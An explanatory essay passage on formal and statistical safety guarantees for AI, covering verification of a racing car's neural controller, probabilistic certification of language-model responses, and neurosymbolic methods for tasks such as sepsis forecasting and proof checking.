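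Probabilistic guarantees, such as safety in 99.9% of runs, are more feasible for complex systems. But they can miss rare events, and they assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the inputs in the analysis. They are also hard to combine with proofs about ordinary software. A proof that a braking program works typically assumes that the obstacle signal is right, and there is no simple way to adapt the proof to a signal that is right 999 times in 1,000.

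Runtime monitoring doesn't depend on a model of the hallway in the same way, but the monitor has no ground truth. If the LiDAR reports open space where there is a wall, the monitor receives the same false reading as the controller. Testing gives no formal guarantee, and researchers lack good measures of how much a set of tests covers. The group still considers testing crucial for critical systems. Driving the real car showed Ivanov and colleagues how much the reflections mattered.

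These methods can make up for some of each other's gaps. The University of Pennsylvania's project page for *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists Alur among the faculty. It proposes using analysis at design time to prove the vehicle safe under stated assumptions, and monitors to check during operation that the assumptions hold. For the racing car, a monitor might look for sudden gaps in the scan and slow the car down. It couldn't always tell a reflection from a real opening, but slowing down for a real opening would only lose time. This seems the most sensible view of Verisig's usefulness, since designers can at least learn from the proof what the monitor should look for.

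### Do formal methods scale to frontier models?

The workshop's group on attacks and defences wrote that strong formal bounds are hard to achieve for large language models. Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is more optimistic. In the abstract of a June 2026 keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) sets out to challenge the assumption that formal methods are too rigid, complex or unscalable for frontier AI. He doesn't name Alur. *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026), which announced an earlier talk by Singh, lists three papers behind the claim, all from his group.

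*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a proof in Alur's sense. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of a word, and so to every possible response. BEAVER takes one prompt and explores the responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Each finished response passes or fails a fixed test, such as a toxicity classifier. Suppose that responses with a total probability of 0.55 have passed, responses with 0.15 have failed, and 0.30 is still unexplored. The true probability of passing is then certain to lie between 0.55 and 0.85, whatever the unexplored responses contain. The team computed such bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, in about two minutes per prompt.

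The certificates are narrow, however. Responses were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence, and the search grows very quickly as they get longer. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the probability of passing is at least 0.9, so a "safe" prompt may produce a bad response up to one time in ten. On code security, BEAVER certified 592 of 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as risky and 214 as safe, and left 694 undecided. Many of those prompts were deliberately adversarial, so the low number of safe results reflects on the models more than on the method. But users who need proof that a model is safe get it less often than users who want proof that it isn't. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial systems.

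A Verisig proof covers every starting position in a continuous strip, whereas a BEAVER certificate covers many possible responses to a single prompt. To assess a model across many prompts, Singh's group uses statistics. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sample conversations from a graph of related questions, have a judge model decide whether any response is catastrophic, and compute a confidence interval for the probability that a conversation contains such a response. They gave up on a yes-or-no guarantee because they think any language model will give a catastrophic answer in some conversation. For the worst model they tested, the certified lower bound on the probability reached 70%.

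This is good evidence of danger, but the same method gives much weaker evidence of safety. If 300 sampled conversations are all harmless, the standard 95% interval still allows a failure rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, a service that held a million such conversations a day would have 12,000 catastrophic ones. This assumes that users' conversations follow the sampled distribution, and an attacker has good reason to depart from it. The NSF working group listed these weaknesses for probabilistic guarantees.

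*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), one of Singh's own papers, largely concedes the point about worst-case proof. It calls traditional verification of a network's internals "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language model systems and concludes that "practical certification is statistical". Singh is therefore right that methods with mathematical guarantees now work on large models, and BEAVER gives firm bounds where the workshop report saw little prospect of them. But neither *Lumos* nor BEAVER extends the kind of proof that Verisig provides to a frontier model.

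Chaudhary and colleagues also apply their method to driving. They certify that Qwen-VL, a model that takes both images and text, gives unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% in scenes of right turns in the rain. Verisig analyzed seven seconds of the racing car's motion through a right turn, while the Lumos test checks the model's replies to generated pictures. Determining whether a car that followed Qwen-VL's advice would hit anything would also require a model of the car and of what its camera would see after each move.

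## The gap between formal guarantees and AI in use

The racing car's safety property is that it must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Few AI systems now in use have a safety property stated this precisely. Nobody has written down the formula that a chatbot's advice or a hospital alarm must satisfy, so part of the gap between formal guarantees and AI in use would remain even if verifiers ran faster.

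### What "safe" and "trusted" mean

Participants in the 2025 NSF workshop defined safety in different ways, which *Science of Safe AI* sorts into three kinds. Safety of system states means that the system never enters a bad state, such as a drone hitting the ceiling. Safety against adversaries means that it withstands people who try to make it fail. Safety for people depends partly on whether the system can explain its behaviour and its limits, because a system can meet the other two definitions and still seem unsafe to those around it.

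Temporal logic works well for describing system states but only partly for describing adversaries. A verifier can prove that a network's output stays the same when an attacker changes each pixel slightly, but the participants pointed out that real disturbances include rain, fog and objects someone has altered. They listed perceived safety among the things no specification language yet captures. The harm also depends on the setting, since a robot that spills water does less damage in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs care.

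Discussing trust in the ASSET Center's *About ASSET*, Alur says that a patient might care more about safety, since a device may deliver medication based on its own decisions, while a clinician might care more about the reasons behind a diagnosis. A proof that a pump never exceeds a maximum dose protects the patient even if the patient can't follow the proof, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why the system flagged a possible infection.

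Alur has also spoken of a "trust gap between developers of AI technology and skeptical users", which he linked to media stories about AI's weaknesses and possible harm. He made the remark in an announcement that The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, reported in February 2024. A proof won't reassure skeptical users unless it covers the harm they worry about.

### Who pays for safety

Another cause is economic, if the workshop report is right that safety is hard to monetise. The report offers no figures, and the researchers who wrote it had an interest in concluding that governments should fund academic work on safety. The claim is also more plausible for chatbots than for cars, because a carmaker whose cars crash loses customers and faces lawsuits, while a chatbot company may never learn that its product gave someone bad medical advice. Even if companies do neglect safety, a government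 could respond by paying for inspections rather than academic research.

Alur's own medical work depends on public money. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers receive grant to develop AI systems supporting personalized medical treatments*, he leads a four-year, $7 million project on breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis. The money comes from ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research that ordinary research or commercial activity can't easily support. But his work also involves companies. Penn Engineering's description of his project with Mayur Naik lists AWS, Google DeepMind, Philips and Toyota as collaborators, and Alur said in Pappas (2023), *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center*, that researchers need industry professionals to help them apply their work to current systems.

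### Alur's case against foundation models

Alur opens his August 2025 lecture with a hospital record and the task of predicting whether the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. His slide about the promised land of generative AI gives the solution as "Just ask an LLM!" He then shows a session with Qwen3, a Chinese language model that writes out its reasoning, and asks whether one can trust the promise, answering "Certainly not yet".

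In the abstract of his NSF lecture, Alur complains that the best models make occasional mistakes even on simple problems and don't reliably explain how they reach their decisions.

The evidence on Alur's slides is uneven. In a newspaper opinion essay that predates models trained to reason at length, Noam Chomsky and others call ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, reports that reasoning models fail to use explicit algorithms and reason inconsistently across puzzles. Alur warns that the paper's empirical methods "may be questionable".

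His best example is a study by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on taxi rides in New York. The network predicted shortest routes with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy dropped sharply when a road was closed, and analysis showed that the map it had learned was wrong. The study shows that a very good score can hide a serious defect, although a network trained only on taxi rides is very different from a general chatbot.

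Alur sets aside the debate about artificial general intelligence to ask when people can act on AI advice. This seems to be a choice of subject rather than a sign of doubt, since the project description he wrote with Naik calls general intelligence a long-term goal.

### Symbols between the network and the answer

Alur's remedy is a neurosymbolic system, in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and an ordinary program computes the answer from them. He illustrates it with a family puzzle. Cristina has two daughters, Sheila and Diana, and Diana's father is Jonathan. Jonathan is also the uncle of Ruth's son, Jeremy. The question is how Sheila is related to Ruth. A slide shows ChatGPT replying that the text doesn't connect them.

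In the neurosymbolic version, GPT only extracts the stated relations, and logical rules infer the others. The reasoning must go roughly like this: Jonathan is Diana's father and Sheila is her sister, so he is Sheila's father too. He is also the uncle of Ruth's son, so he is Ruth's brother. Sheila is therefore Ruth's niece.

The first two steps are usually true, but sisters can have different fathers, and Jonathan might be the brother of Jeremy's father. The logic is exact, but the rules contain some of their writer's guesses about families. A reader can at least find and dispute those guesses, which is much harder to do with whatever happened inside ChatGPT.

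The sepsis forecast, which Alur described as ongoing work, has the same structure. Under the international Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems, rises by at least two points. A pre-trained network forecasts six clinical values, including platelet count, bilirubin and creatinine, and a program then computes the score to predict whether sepsis will begin within four hours.

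*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by another team, gives an example of the rule. A patient with a suspected infection has a SOFA score of 6. The platelet count is forecast to rise from 235 to 295, and neither value adds points. Bilirubin is forecast to stay at 1.8, which adds one point both times. With the other organs included, the future score is 5, a change of −1, so the prediction is no sepsis. A doctor can question any of these numbers and compare them with the next blood test.

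Independent work on sepsis records gives a reason to combine rules with neural networks. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) checks whether hospitals followed treatment guidelines. It notes that rule-based programs fail when a record uses a synonym or a drug's trade name, while purely neural systems produce risk scores that nobody can interpret.

### Training a network through a program

Training data often give only the final answer, not the symbols that the network passes to the program. Training algorithms normally compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the error. An ordinary program has no gradient, because its result jumps if the network reads a 7 instead of a 1. One solution is to write the program in a logic language that does have gradients, such as Scallop, which Naik helped to develop. *Data-Efficient Learning with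 Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which Alur co-wrote, presents an algorithm called ISED that works with any program it can run.

The name stands for infer, sample, estimate and descend. Suppose the training example is three images of the handwritten formula 1 + 2, and the only label is the result, 3.

In the infer step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible symbols for each image. In the sample step, ISED draws combinations of symbols from these probabilities and runs the program on each. For example, if it draws 7 + 2 (with symbol probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8) and 3 × 3 (with 0.1 for each symbol), the program returns 9 for both.

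In the estimate step, ISED scores each combination by its least likely symbol and each result by its best combination. Here 7 + 2 scores 0.3 and 3 × 3 scores 0.1, so the result 9 scores 0.3. This score does have a gradient, because ISED computes it from the network's probabilities alone. Since 9 is the wrong result, the descend step adjusts the weights to lower its score. The score depends only on the 0.3 probability that the first image is a 7, so the step lowers that probability and leaves the others as they are. ISED can instead multiply the probabilities within each combination and add up the results. The score is then 0.192 + 0.001 = 0.193, and the correction affects every symbol.

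ISED rewards any combination that produces the right result, even a misreading such as 3 × 1. This hardly matters over thousands of varied formulas, since a network that reads 1 as 3 will soon get other results wrong. With fewer or more uniform examples, a network could learn symbols that lead to correct answers but don't mean what their names suggest. In his slides, Alur calls the intermediate labels "symbolic and trusted explanations", a description that would be wrong for such a network.

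### Correct programs and wrong symbols

ISED reached 97.3% accuracy on handwritten formulas, slightly above Scallop's 96.7%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also trained it to identify eleven plant species from only 330 photographs of leaves. The network predicted each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and either a decision tree or GPT-4 then named the species. Accuracy was 82% with the tree and 80% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 version was about four percentage points more accurate than a purely neural network, and the gain was 31 points when the task was to recognise rooms from the objects in them.

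In the room task, though, the "program" is a call to GPT-4. Alur's slides list the advantages of components in classical programming languages: they are deterministic, and people can audit or verify them. GPT-4 has neither advantage, so the larger of these two gains provides little evidence about verifiability.

The method also scales badly. When adding handwritten digits, ISED got 87% of totals right for twelve digits but only 8% for sixteen, even with 1,600 sampled combinations per training example. Another method, IndeCateR+, got 84% right for sixteen.

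*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025), which Alur also co-authored, went up to 1,024 digits. Its algorithm splits the addition into ten rounds of adding pairs and represents each small sum by a compressed table of its inputs and outputs. Training uses these tables, while testing uses the exact program. The network learned from the totals alone to read single digits with 93.7% accuracy, but it got only 2.7% of the totals right.

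The addition program made no mistakes. If a network reads each digit correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads all n digits correctly with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99, this is 85% for sixteen digits and 0.003% for 1,024. For p = 0.937 and 1,024 digits, it is practically zero, so nearly all the correct totals must have come from misreadings that cancelled out. The workshop participants wanted to count correct answers reached for the wrong reasons as unsafe.

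Diagnosing sepsis requires far fewer symbols, but a small error in one of them can change the diagnosis. The SOFA table gives one point for a bilirubin level of 1.8 and two points for 2.0 or above. If a patient is just at the threshold for sepsis, a forecast of 1.9 instead of 2.0 removes the diagnosis, even though the program adds up the points correctly.

These forecasts are hard to make. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which Alur co-authored, tested six models on tasks that included predicting sepsis within 90 minutes. The best model had an AUROC of 0.69, meaning it ranked a patient who would develop sepsis above one who wouldn't 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team computed the correct answers from the Sepsis-3 definition, so a program with perfect inputs would have made no errors. All the difficulty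 was in supplying those inputs, which a neurosymbolic system leaves to the neural network.

None of the six models was neurosymbolic, but one shared part of Alur's design. This model, a version of the small language model GPT-2, predicted the patient's next measurements and then derived a risk from them. It was about as accurate on sepsis as the version without this step (0.658 against 0.656), and its risk scores fluctuated far less from one moment to the next. But it was less accurate and less stable than that version at predicting general deterioration. This is weak evidence about Alur's design, because a learned layer took the place of the SOFA program, but it gives no reason to expect intermediate values alone to improve accuracy.

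Somebody also has to choose the symbols, which Alur's slides list among the challenges that the lecture does not cover. Sepsis is a favourable example because an international panel of doctors had already chosen them. But the six values on his slide don't include the suspicion of infection that the definition requires, so the system must get that elsewhere. A formula that doesn't mention the box has the same kind of gap.

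Alur's group doesn't always require a separate program. In *CAMEL*, Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast abnormal heart rhythms from electrocardiograms. It explains its forecasts with measurements doctors know, such as the interval between beats, and it outperformed GPT-5.2 by more than 10%. But another language model, Gemini, wrote the explanations it learned from, using features that cardiologists had checked. A SOFA program can only produce a score from its measurements, whereas nothing forces CAMEL's forecast to follow from the measurements it cites.

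### The diagnosis in late 2026

The complaint about simple problems has held up least well. By April 2026, Alur himself had co-written *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which begins by acknowledging that frontier models win gold medals in mathematics competitions and settle difficult open problems. A family puzzle that some version of ChatGPT failed to solve is poor evidence about such models.

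To study how to trust a proof written in ordinary language, Naik and colleagues had language models judge proofs that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%. Some judges repeated a flawed step as if it were sound, while others filled in a missing argument and passed the proof. On one dataset, the small model improved from 75.5% to 85.2% when it was called twelve times using eight different prompts and a proof needed at least eight votes to be accepted. The job therefore doesn't require a frontier model, but many verdicts are still wrong.

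They used such judges partly because automatic translation into formal proofs still struggled with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary mathematical writing. An AI system can avoid this difficulty by writing its proof in a formal language from the start. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems this way, though people first had to translate the problems into the formal language by hand. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs of much harder theorems.

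These successes support Alur's main claim. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because an ordinary program checks every step. The AI and the checker together form a neurosymbolic system in the broad sense used in his slides, which include FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that makes mathematical discoveries by searching for programs. This approach also avoids much of the trouble of choosing symbols for each task, since one formal language can express a great deal of mathematics.

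But a checker needs an exact statement to check. People can write one for an Olympiad problem, but no proof can establish what a patient's bilirubin level will be tonight. Better models can make that forecast more accurate but can't guarantee it. Alur and Naik's claim that scaling up data and models "does not guarantee reliability or interpretability" therefore still holds. It is a modest claim, not a prediction that large models would keep failing at easy tasks. The complaint about explanations also stands, because a judge that silently repairs a proof gives a misleading account of why the proof is correct.

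The workshop report's claim that the industry gives safety less priority needs some qualification, because leading companies clearly don't ignore it. In July 2023, well before the workshop, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test their AI systems before release. Leading companies have made further voluntary commitments since. These are promises to governments, not features that customers paid for, so they are consistent with the report's claim. If buyers rewarded safety well enough, governments would have had less reason to ask. The testers also have to decide which kind of safety to test, and for most of what these companies sell there is still no formula to test it against.
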